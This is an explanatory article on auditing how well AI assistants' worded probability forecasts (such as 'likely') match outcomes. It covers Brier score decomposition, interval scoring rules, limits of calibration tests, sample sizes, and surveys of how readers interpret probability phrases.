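# Auditing the Long-Run Calibration of AI Forecasts Written in Prose

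## What a prose forecast is and what calibration means

An AI assistant answering a question about a mortgage might write, "The central bank is likely to cut rates this spring." This is a prose forecast, a statement about a future event that gives the likelihood in words, or only implies it, rather than as a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) observe in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that AI systems mostly express uncertainty this way. An audit compares such forecasts with later events to check whether the things an assistant calls likely happen about as often as the word suggests. Meteorologists have long done this for numerical forecasts, but an auditor of prose forecasts first has to work out what forecast the words express.

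The sentence about the central bank contains an event (a rate cut), a deadline (the end of spring), a probability phrase ("likely") and unstated conditions, such as inflation continuing to fall. All four are imprecise. Central banks set several rates, and it is unclear whether a very small cut counts, or one that the bank reverses a month later. Spring may end on 31 May or in late June, or late in the year if the bank is Australian. If a war breaks out in April and the bank holds rates, the author can fairly say that the forecast assumed peace, but a reader can fairly object that the author never stated that assumption.

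Scoring requires a yes or no on whether the event happened and a number for how likely it was, and the sentence supplies neither. Resolution is the decision about whether a forecast event happened. Resolution criteria are the written rules for that decision, and they specify what counts as the event, the deadline, and the source to be used.

Real forecasts are often vaguer than the invented one. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) takes examples from Stratfor, a private intelligence company. Stratfor gave an Iranian cleric "a fair chance" of entering the Assembly of Experts in 2006, which could mean 20%, 50% or 80%. It also predicted that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme would likely end with Tehran "eventually backing down". That forecast has no deadline, and a negotiated settlement might count as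 Tehran backing down, as its opponents backing down, or as neither.

Writers of such documents defended the vagueness to Lehner and colleagues. They said that "backing down" compactly conveys that a government will accept less than it wanted, and that a percentage can suggest precision the forecaster does not have. Both points are reasonable, but vague phrases can also deprive forecasters of useful feedback. Lehner and colleagues expect hindsight to distort forecasters' memory of what a phrase meant, so that they remember "fair chance" as a low probability if the event did not happen and a high one if it did.

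Some prose forecasts are clear enough for an auditor to use almost as written. The defence scientist David Mandel, writing in Policy Options, quotes a Canadian intelligence analyst who judged it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war "in the coming six months". The analyst's unit had recorded a probability of 1 in 10 beside the phrase.

### Scoring ten forecasts

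We assume for now that each phrase has already been assigned a probability. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one failed 70% forecast shows very little, because three in ten of them should fail.

If five of ten central banks cut rates this spring, the base rate, meaning the share of events in the set that happen, is 50%. A forecaster gives five of the banks an 80% chance of cutting, and four of them cut. The forecaster gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them cuts, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated at both levels.

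The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast that a bank will cut adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, to the total if the bank cuts and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it holds. A 20% forecast adds 0.64 if the bank cuts and 0.04 if it holds. Eight of the ten forecasts add 0.04 each and two add 0.64 each, for a total of 1.60 and a mean of 0.16.

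Another forecaster says 50% for every bank. Half of the banks cut, so this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from the forecasts which banks will cut. Each forecast has a squared error of 0.25, so the mean is 0.25. This forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not.

| Forecaster | Five banks, of which four cut | Five banks, of which one cuts | Brier score |
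|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, with discrimination | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Underconfident | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Base rate only | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecaster's probabilities are more extreme than the outcomes warrant, and the underconfident forecaster's are less extreme. Both rank the banks in the same order as the calibrated forecaster, so all three have the same discrimination and differ only in the probabilities they assign. In a prose forecast, those probabilities may be phrases, and a conversion is any rule that turns such a phrase into a number. A conversion that gives "likely" the wrong number will distort the measured calibration, but it won't affect discrimination if it keeps the phrases in the right order. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, though a standard decomposition can separate them.

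The score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), an article by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say something other than what they believed. In his example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.095, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. (Brier's printed figures are twice these because he counted the errors for both "rain" and "no rain".) But nobody knows the base rate in advance. A forecaster who took 20% from the climate records and repeated it ten times would have scored 0.22.

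Brier also wrote that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because one must also know how often the forecast probabilities approach 0 or 1. An advisor who answers every question with "it could go either way" may be well calibrated without being useful.

Ten forecasts are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a forecaster, because with five banks at each level, one different decision changes the observed frequency by 20 percentage points.

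### Whose probability is it?

An auditor of prose forecasts has to choose which probability to measure: the one the author had in mind, the one a lexicon assigns, or the inferred probability. A lexicon is a published list that fixes a number or a range for each probability phrase. The inferred probability is the number a reader assigns to the event from the text alone, setting aside personal belief.

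Whether a forecaster is judged well calibrated can depend on whose reading of a word the auditor uses. Suppose an advisor writes "likely" a hundred times and the event happens sixty times. If the advisor meant 60%, the calibration is perfect. But in Wark's survey of 240 American intelligence analysts, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, the most common reading of "likely" was 70%, and for readers who share it the advisor is overconfident by ten percentage points. Using a published lexicon doesn't settle the matter, because lexicons differ. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, by Ho, Budescu and colleagues, reports that "likely" means 55% to 80% in the American intelligence lexicon but more than 66% in the UN climate panel's, so the advisor's 60% fits the first range but not the second.

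The right target depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to improve the author's judgment needs the intended probability, and someone worried about the people who act on the advice needs the inferred one. A lexicon is a fair standard if the author has agreed to follow it, but it captures what readers infer only if they use the words in the same way. Ho and colleagues note that speakers naively assume others share their interpretation of a phrase.

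In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, a cofounder of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled a March 1951 estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgment was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

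Kent then asked the colleagues on the Board of National Estimates who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind. Each gave a different answer, from about 20 to 80 at the lowest to 80 to 20 at the highest. Kent was most disturbed that people who had worked on the text together had failed to communicate even with one another, and this was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series. An auditor may therefore find that a text written by several people has no single intended probability to recover.

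Kent's remedy was a fixed vocabulary. Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first listed eleven phrases and tried to attach odds to them, then decided that such fine distinctions were unjustified and started again from the numbers. Their second attempt had five levels: "almost certain" at 93%, "probable" at 75%, "chances about even" at 50%, "probably not" at 30% and "almost certainly not" at 7%, each give or take 5 to 12 points. These ranges leave gaps, for example between 12% and 20%, and Ho and colleagues point out that the table was not based on systematic research into how analysts or their readers understood the words.

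Kent assigned no number to "possible". He wanted to reserve it, along with "could", "may" and "might", for important things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. Under that rule, a forecast that something "could happen" contains no probability to score. Not all readers followed this rule. In Wark's survey, the most common value analysts gave for "could" was 50%, though only 60% of them answered within ten points of it. Agreement was even lower for "serious possibility", with answers ranging from roughly 25% to 95%.

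Some of Kent's colleagues liked the table, and many laughed at it. Others, whom he called the "poets", argued that artificial definitions gave language a false precision. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and the CIA later conceded in a headnote to his essay that the attempt to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

### When the author is a language model

Kent could at least ask the authors what they had meant. An auditor can ask a language model the same question and get a number, but there is little reason to assume that the prose was based on that number.

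The confidence a model states as a number can differ greatly from the confidence its wording conveys. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, put exam questions to 80 models, took a numerical uncertainty score from each, and had another model judge how much uncertainty the wording conveyed. The wording was better calibrated than the scores and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave one small model, Qwen3-4B, puzzles whose answer the evidence left open, such as a pencil that might be in either of two boxes. Answering in words, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these cases. When asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, it gave the top score in 80% of them. These are puzzles and exam questions,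 not forecasts, and a larger model might be more consistent, but an auditor who relied on Qwen3-4B's scores would have badly misjudged how much certainty its prose expressed.

On real forecasting questions, the stated number can also differ from information inside the model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast. Answers to which the model gave a probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether each answer would prove correct. The probe was no better than the stated probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its average calibration error was less than half as large (0.044 against 0.093). The result shows that more than one number could be considered the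 model's own probability, though it doesn't establish that the probe's output is what the model "really meant", since the researchers fitted the probe to outcomes.

A model may use the same hedging phrase for different degrees of confidence in different subjects, such as "likely" in medicine and "likely" in history. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether each model used such phrases consistently, even if not as people do. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it, then averaged that confidence for each phrase. The averages held up fairly well within one set of questions and worse across sets. GPT-5's typical error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, while Gemini 3.1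 Pro's rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on a related measure, where 1 means that wording matches internal confidence perfectly and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated.

Some of the mismatch between a model's probability and its prose comes from the choice of words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, most of them small, the probability and asked only for the best of seven phrases. The models still chose phrases whose order did not match that of the probabilities. Petridis and colleagues had 19 models turn a number into a phrase and, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. Most of the models, including the frontier ones, returned a number reasonably close to the original, but for a few the result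 was indistinguishable from chance. A good model can therefore use probability phrases coherently, but this test does not show whether it had the right number in the first place.

One option is to assign each phrase a probability based on how often the model has been right when using it, rather than on what the model meant. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found that values taken from human surveys often fitted models poorly, so they chose for each phrase the number that best predicted whether the model's answers were correct. That number helps a user decide how far to trust a model's "probably", but it can't be used to test whether the model is calibrated. If an auditor sets "likely" at 60% because 60% of the events the model called likely happened, the model will look calibrated on those events regardless of what it meant or what its readers believed.

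## How words can be scored: the mathematics

Once a conversion has assigned each phrase a number, an auditor can compute a Brier score for prose just as for numerical forecasts. A bad score may come from hard questions, from a forecaster who cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones, or from a conversion that gives the words the wrong numbers. The standard decomposition of the score separates these causes.

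### The parts of a Brier score

Suppose an auditor groups N forecasts by phrase, and n of them use a given phrase. The conversion reads that phrase as the probability f, and the events it describes happen with frequency o. The base rate over all N forecasts is b. Then

Brier score = b(1 − b) − Σ (n/N)(o − b)² + Σ (n/N)(f − o)²

where Σ means adding up over all the phrases.

The first term is the outcome variance. It depends only on the questions, and it equals the score a forecaster would get by giving the base rate every time. It peaks at 0.25 when half the events happen. When only 5% happen it is 0.0475, so a low Brier score on rare events may reflect no skill. The second term is discrimination, which grows as the frequencies for different phrases spread out from the base rate. It is subtracted because lower scores are better. The third term is the calibration error.

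For the calibrated forecaster of ten central banks in the previous section, the sum is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16. The overconfident forecaster, who said 100% and 0% about the same two groups of banks, gets 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.20. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, report the same three terms for 1,514 forecasts by intelligence analysts: 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. The analysts' discrimination offsets about three quarters of the outcome variance, and their miscalibration adds little to the score.

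*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes forecasting as sorting days into bins and labeling each bin with a probability. In its example, it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry one has sorted the days perfectly, so the Brier score of 0.0625 comes entirely from wrong labels. The forecaster who said 50% for every bank put them all in one bin with the correct label, so the forecasts didn't distinguish between banks.

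In prose forecasts, the forecaster's choice of phrase sorts the forecasts into groups, and the conversion assigns each group a probability. A wrong conversion therefore affects only the calibration error, as long as each phrase has its own number. If a lexicon gives "likely" and "probable" the same number, it merges two groups, which can lower discrimination but never raise it, so it is safer to compute discrimination from the original phrases.

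The Brier score is one of many proper scores, which give forecasters their best expected result when they state what they believe. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that every proper score can be split in a similar way into calibration error and a remainder, and that the choice of score can change which forecaster ranks higher. In their example, one forecaster matches the calibrated bank forecaster above, saying 80% for five events and 20% for the other five. The second says 50% six times, 100% twice and 0% twice, and is also perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but does slightly worse on the spherical score, another proper score. An auditor comparing advisors should therefore choose the score before seeing the results.

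### What a misread phrase costs

Consider a single phrase that the auditor reads as f, and whose events happen with frequency o. A share o of the forecasts has a squared error of (1 − f)², and the rest have f². The average is

o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f² = o(1 − o) + (f − o)²

The first part is the variance of events within the bin, which no conversion can reduce. The second part is the error added by converting to the wrong number.

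If 80% of the events an advisor calls "likely" happen, the unavoidable part of the average Brier score for those events is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Reading "likely" as 0.75 adds 0.0025, for an average of 0.1625. Reading it as 0.60 adds 0.04, for an average of 0.20. The second error is four times as large and adds sixteen times as much to the score, so lexicons that differ by a few points will give nearly the same Brier score, while a gap of 20 points matters. A forecast of 50% for every event would score 0.25. The advisor's advantage over that forecast is at most 0.09, and reading "likely" as 0.60 removes almost half of it.

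If the auditor reads the word as a 0.60 probability, the advisor looks underconfident by 20 points, but the auditor cannot tell from the outcomes alone whether the advisor was too cautious or the word was misread. The measured calibration error always depends on both the advisor's forecasts and the auditor's conversion of words into probabilities.

### The trap in fitted conversions

An advisor always looks calibrated when the auditor assigns each phrase its own observed frequency, because the misreading term in the formula is zero when f equals o. Foster and Hart point out that relabelling forecasts this way after the event leaves discrimination unchanged and lowers the Brier score by exactly the old calibration error. Switching to another proper score will not reveal the relabelling, because Foster and Hart prove that the same relabelling is optimal under every proper score.

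A fitted conversion can give an advisor zero calibration error even when its words mislead users. Suppose that events an advisor calls "likely" happen 20% of the time and events it calls "unlikely" happen 80% of the time. The fitted conversion assigns 0.20 to "likely" and 0.80 to "unlikely", which gives the advisor perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.16. A user who read "likely" as 0.80 and "unlikely" as 0.20 would have scored 0.52, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

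Fitting also exaggerates skill when phrases are rare. A phrase that appears once has an observed frequency of either 0 or 1, so its fitted forecast is always exactly right. A language model that varies its wording, using "quite likely" in one forecast and "likely on balance" in another, could reach a Brier score of zero if the auditor fitted every variant separately. Ten uses per phrase are still too few. If the true rate is 80% and the events are independent, the fitted number will score 0.144 on average on the ten forecasts used to fit it and 0.176 on later ones. Someone who knew the true rate would average 0.16 on both.

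Fitting the conversion from words to probabilities on earlier forecasts and scoring it on later ones guards against overfitting. The same applies to simpler corrections, such as the one-parameter adjustment that Mandel and Barnes fitted to their analysts' probabilities, though a single parameter fitted to 1,514 forecasts is unlikely to overfit much.

Foster and Hart propose a rolling version, in which a phrase's probability is how often the predicted events happened the previous times the forecaster used it. They prove that this does as well as the hindsight fit in the long run, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The guarantee is weak at first. With five phrases, their argument shows that the Brier score is at most about 0.085 worse than the hindsight fit's after 300 forecasts, and 0.012 worse after 3,000. With ordinary outcomes, the gap would usually be much smaller than these limits.

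Passing a later test shows that a fitted conversion has captured a consistent use of phrases by the advisor over time, but not that readers understand those phrases the same way. In the extreme case above, the fit would pass every later test while the advisor kept misleading its readers.

### Phrases that stand for ranges

The American intelligence lexicon defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. Checking calibration against a range is simple, since any observed frequency between 55% and 80% is consistent with "likely". Scoring individual forecasts is harder because the Brier score needs a single probability.

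The obvious choice is to score each phrase as the midpoint of its range, 0.675 for "likely" and 0.875 for "very likely". An honest forecaster who believes an event has a 78% chance would say "likely". But 0.78 is 0.105 away from the midpoint of "likely" and only 0.095 away from the midpoint of "very likely", so the forecaster can expect a better score by overstating. The same holds for every belief between 77.5%, halfway between the two midpoints, and the official boundary at 80%.

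Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, prove that midpoint scoring is proper only if all the ranges are equally wide. They also derive the general form of the scores that are proper for any fixed set of ranges. The argument starts at a boundary. A forecaster whose belief is exactly 80% should expect the same score from either phrase. Write X for the outcome, coded 1 or 0 as in the Brier score. The difference between the two scores must then average to zero when the chance of X = 1 is 80%, and the only differences that do so are multiples of X − 0.80. In general, at a boundary a,

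score of lower phrase − score of higher phrase = c(X − a)

where c is a positive constant. For a forecaster with belief q, the expected gain from moving up to the higher phrase is c(q − a), which is positive exactly when q is above a.

Each boundary therefore works like a bet that costs a and pays 1 if the event happens. Forecasters who want the best expected score accept every bet priced below their probability for the event and refuse the rest, which leaves them at the phrase whose range contains that probability. Adding up the bets gives the full threshold score. The constants can be any positive numbers, so an auditor can give more weight to the boundaries that matter most for decisions.

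One choice of constants gives a formula as simple as the Brier score. If c is the combined width of the two neighbouring ranges, the score for a phrase running from a lower end l to an upper end u is

(X − l)(X − u)

which equals the midpoint Brier score minus a quarter of the squared width. Midpoint scoring is unfair to "likely" because it leaves out this allowance for width, and "likely" has the wider range. When all ranges are equally wide the allowance is the same for every phrase and makes no difference to the forecaster's choice.

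| Score and phrase | Event happens | Event does not happen | Expected score at a belief of 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, "likely" | 0.106 | 0.456 | 0.183 |
| Midpoint, "very likely" | 0.016 | 0.766 | 0.181 |
| Threshold, "likely" | 0.090 | 0.440 | 0.167 |
| Threshold, "very likely" | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.175 |

Under the threshold score, the honest choice again scores best. Threshold scores are on a different scale from midpoint scores, so comparisons are meaningful only within each pair of rows.

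Mitchell and Ferro tested the size of this effect on real rain probabilities from the British and Australian weather services. They worked out which range a forecaster would publish to maximise their score under midpoint scoring. For forecasts 12 hours ahead, that range would have differed from the honest one 5% of the time at Heathrow and 11.5% of the time at Perth, and the forecasters' measured skill would have barely changed. Midpoint scoring should therefore do little harm when an auditor scores old texts whose writers didn't expect to be scored. Training a model on midpoint scores is riskier, because the training would push it to write "very likely" when its estimate was 78%.

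### When the forecaster chooses the range

An advisor may instead write "somewhere between 60% and 80%", choosing both ends itself because the evidence does not support a single number. The threshold score does not cover this case because it assumes that the forecaster has one probability in mind and picks from a fixed list.

Range forecasts can be scored when they predict a quantity. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes the score that the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used for case numbers and deaths, which adds the width of the range to a penalty for how far the true count fell outside it. But when the range is a probability, such as 60% to 80%, nobody can check whether it contained the right answer, because the outcome of an event is either 0 or 1.

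A score is strictly proper if an honest forecast does better than every alternative. Konek cites a 2012 result by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a similar theorem. It calls a score proper if an honest forecast does at least as well as any other under every probability the forecaster considers possible, and it shows that only a score that gives all forecasts the same value meets this condition.

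Suppose one forecaster believes the chance is exactly 60% and another believes it is somewhere from 60% to 80%. No score can make honesty strictly better for the first and never worse for the second. Honesty is strictly better for the first only if "60%" has a better expected score than "60% to 80%" when the true chance is 60%. But the second forecaster also considers 60% possible, so "60% to 80%" must do at least as well as "60%" in that same case.

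Singh and colleagues get around the theorem by including the person who will use the forecast. This decision-maker has to reduce the range to a single probability before acting. For instance, putting a quarter of the weight on the lower end and three quarters on the upper turns a range of 60% to 80% into 75%. If forecasters knew the weights in advance, they could just report 75%, so the decision-maker announces only the probability of drawing each set of weights. After receiving the forecast, the decision-maker draws the weights at random, acts on the resulting probability and pays the forecaster a share of the proceeds. Misstating either end of the range would lead to worse decisions under some of the possible weights, so honesty has the highest expected payoff as long as every set of weights has some chance of being drawn.

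This solution works only if forecasters judge their own prospects by the decision-maker's mixing rule and the decision-maker has a unique best action for every probability. It also requires an exchange before the forecast, so it cannot be used on prose that already exists. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue that imprecise forecasts can be judged only in relation to a particular decision and a model of the data, and they show that the forecast with the best score need not be calibrated. For most audits of prose, a fixed list of ranges is more workable.

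### What "the long run" means

All of these calculations compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies, which become stable only over many events. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* defined calibration over a "conceptually infinite" sequence of daily weather forecasts. The definition does not require the days to be alike or assume that each day had a "true" probability of rain.

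Dawid proved that forecasters whose probabilities are coherent (that is, obey the laws of probability) must expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. They must also expect to be calibrated on any infinite subset of days, as long as whoever picks the subset decides whether to include each day before knowing its outcome. Otherwise, an auditor could select only the dry days and find that rain never followed a forecast of 30%.

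The theorem lets auditors make the test harder by applying it only to some forecasts, such as those on medical questions or those made just after a surprise, if they choose the subset in advance. Someone who always forecasts the long-run frequency of rain will pass the test over all days. But if wet days tend to follow wet days, that person will fail the test on days after rain.

Whether forecasters should expect to be calibrated also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, consider forecasters who do not learn the earlier outcomes and who see the events as interchangeable. Such forecasters should expect to be calibrated only if they also see the events as independent. An AI advisor that makes hundreds of forecasts for next year without seeing any results is in this position. If it has misjudged the economy, its forecasts of interest rates,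 house prices and unemployment may all be wrong, so even a coherent forecaster would allow for being miscalibrated.

Dawid found his theorem uncomfortable. It requires coherent forecasters to be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run, although real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it. A coherent forecaster who gets regular feedback cannot treat a bad record as a reason to recalibrate, because the forecasts should already have taken that record into account.

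### Passing the test without knowing the subject

A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes a game in which an adversary chooses the outcomes and tries to make the forecaster miscalibrated. The adversary can defeat any fixed rule by sending rain whenever the rule gives a probability of rain below 50% and dry weather otherwise. But a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can ensure that the stated probabilities end up arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever the adversary does.

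*Calibration*, a later survey by the same two researchers (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof. The forecaster tries to keep the calibration error low using only multiples of some small step, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. Suppose that Nature, the player who chooses the weather, must reveal its strategy, including any randomisation, before play begins. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest step. Over enough days, the observed frequencies will almost certainly be close to the forecasts. The minimax theorem of game theory says that in a finite game of this kind, a player who can guarantee a result when moving second can also guarantee it on average when moving first, by randomising. So there is a random forecasting rule that keeps the expected calibration error low against every possible sequence of weather, using only past forecasts and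 outcomes and no meteorology.

A forecaster can crudely improve its calibration record by making deliberately bad forecasts. Suppose an advisor means 75% by "likely", and 90 of the 100 events it has called likely have happened, so it looks underconfident. If it then calls 20 practically impossible events "likely" and none of them happens, its record becomes 90 out of 120, exactly 75%, and the calibration error for the word falls to zero. But the average Brier score for these forecasts worsens from 0.1125 to 0.1875, because the advisor has used the same word for near-impossible events and probable ones.

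Harder tests do not fully solve the problem. Foster and Vohra give the example of a forecaster who says 50% every day while the weather repeats a pattern of two dry days and two wet ones. The forecasts match the frequencies overall, on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, which are always wet. More checks of this sort will catch more patterns. But the survey also describes a theorem by Sandroni about tests that give a result after a finite number of forecasts. If someone who knew the true probabilities would very probably pass such a test, an ignorant forecaster could very probably pass it too, by using a random strategy chosen for that test.

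These results show what is possible in principle. The strategies can require enormous computation, and Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which, as far as anyone knows, nobody can do efficiently. We have no reason to suspect that a chatbot runs such a scheme when it answers a question about mortgage rates. Even so, an audit should treat good calibration as weak evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone, because sorting events well takes knowledge that a calibration trick does not supply.

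A Brier score still needs a comparison, because nobody knows in advance how predictable a set of events is. A score of 0.16 might be excellent for forecasts of coups but terrible for forecasts of sunrises. Foster and Vohra therefore consider proper scores good for comparing forecasters but unsuitable for certifying one in isolation. The natural comparison is with other forecasters who answered the same questions at the same time, including one who gave only base rates. If one of them knows the true probabilities, the comparison can identify that forecaster, but it cannot show that any of them does.

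### How many forecasts a verdict needs

Real audits have to stop after finitely many forecasts, and chance alone will then move the observed frequency away from its long-run value. For n independent forecasts that share a phrase, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(o(1 − o)/n)

If 75% of 50 "likely" events happened, the margin of error is 12 percentage points, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anything from 63% to 87%. That covers most of the American range for "likely" and part of the range for "very likely". With 300 forecasts, the margin falls to 5 points and the range narrows to 70% to 80%. Halving the margin takes four times as many forecasts. Each phrase needs its own sample, so an audit of five equally common phrases would need about 1,500 forecasts to get a margin close to five points on each.

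Small samples inflate the calibration error as well, because squaring turns chance deviations in either direction into positive numbers. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected error of o(1 − o)/n for each phrase. At a frequency of 0.75, this is about 0.004 with 50 forecasts and 0.019 with ten. The second figure is larger than the calibration error of 0.016 in the audit by Mandel and Barnes.

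The formula for the margin assumes independent events, but forecasts often come in clusters with related outcomes. Ten forecasts about ten central banks may all depend on whether oil prices jump. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of forecasts in each cluster and r is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. With ten forecasts per cluster and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. An audit of 300 "likely" forecasts then carries about as much information as 107 independent ones, and its margin widens from 5 points to 8. This margin doesn't include errors in judging whether the events happened, which a later section covers.

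Asking more questions about the same subjects soon adds little information. The 300 forecasts in this example fall into 30 clusters. Collecting 3,000 forecasts from those same 30 clusters would give the auditor only as much information as about 144 independent forecasts, while 3,000 forecasts spread over 300 clusters would give as much as about 1,070.

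## Surveys of what probability words mean to readers

To choose how to convert probability phrases into numbers, an auditor needs to know how people read them and how much those readings differ. *CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026) presents an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order and without a surrounding sentence. *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026) tabulates the answers.

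| Phrase | Median reading | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 50% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% |

Readers agree most near the ends of the scale and at 50%. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around their mean, is 4 points for "about even", 6 for "almost certain", 10 for "likely" and 21 for "realistic possibility". Even if the average reading of "likely" is correct, the spread adds about 0.01 (0.10 squared) to readers' average Brier score. For "realistic possibility" it adds 0.04, as much as misreading a word by 20 points. Most respondents were native English speakers, and Thimons suspects that many encounter probability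 language at work, so the wider public may disagree more.

In older surveys, the average numbers readers assign to probability words look stable. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, pooled 20 studies of 52 expressions. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between groups such as students, physicians and science writers, and Mosteller and Youtz thought a common code might be feasible. The way of asking also seems to matter little. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked for the best number for a phrase, the range of acceptable numbers, and the phrases that suited a given number, and the three methods agreed closely. Respondents treated "probable" and "likely" as synonyms, so a lexicon that merges them should lose little, unless a particular author uses them differently.

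Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and found mean readings for 35 phrases, from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". Mosteller and Youtz had put "impossible" at 1%. For 29 of the 35 phrases, the studies differed by much more than chance would explain, though Vogel and colleagues describe the results as a consensus across studies. Only one of the 21 studies sampled patients, and about half sampled students.

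Readers agree more on the order of probability phrases than on the numbers they assign to them. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but gave them considerably different values. An audit can therefore measure discrimination more reliably than calibration.

### "Possible" and "unlikely"

Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as the exception to their stable averages because it meant distinctly different things to different people. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the middle half of people's readings of the word spanned as much as 43 percentage points. The word is also vague to each individual. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, review an experiment in which people gave the lowest and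 highest probability that each phrase could represent. The typical range was about 10 points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

Readers may disagree about "possible" because the word literally rules out only a probability of zero, while people seldom mention remote chances. Some readers take the word literally, and others infer that the speaker meant a substantial chance. Adding an adjective doesn't help much, since "realistic possibility" produced the widest disagreement in Kucharski's quiz. The median of 40% for "could happen" is therefore a poor guide to what any one reader understood, which somewhat supports Kent's wish to leave such words without a number.

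Readers place negative phrases closer to 0% than they place the matching positive phrases to 100%. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) found that 188 people put "quite likely" at 79% on average and "quite unlikely" at 11%, rather than the 21% that symmetry would suggest. Mosteller and Youtz offer a rule of thumb that a negation, or a modifier such as "very", halves the distance to the relevant end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points from certainty, then "very likely" means 85% and "unlikely" means 15%. An auditor who converts "unlikely" by subtracting the value of "likely" from 100% will therefore set it too high.

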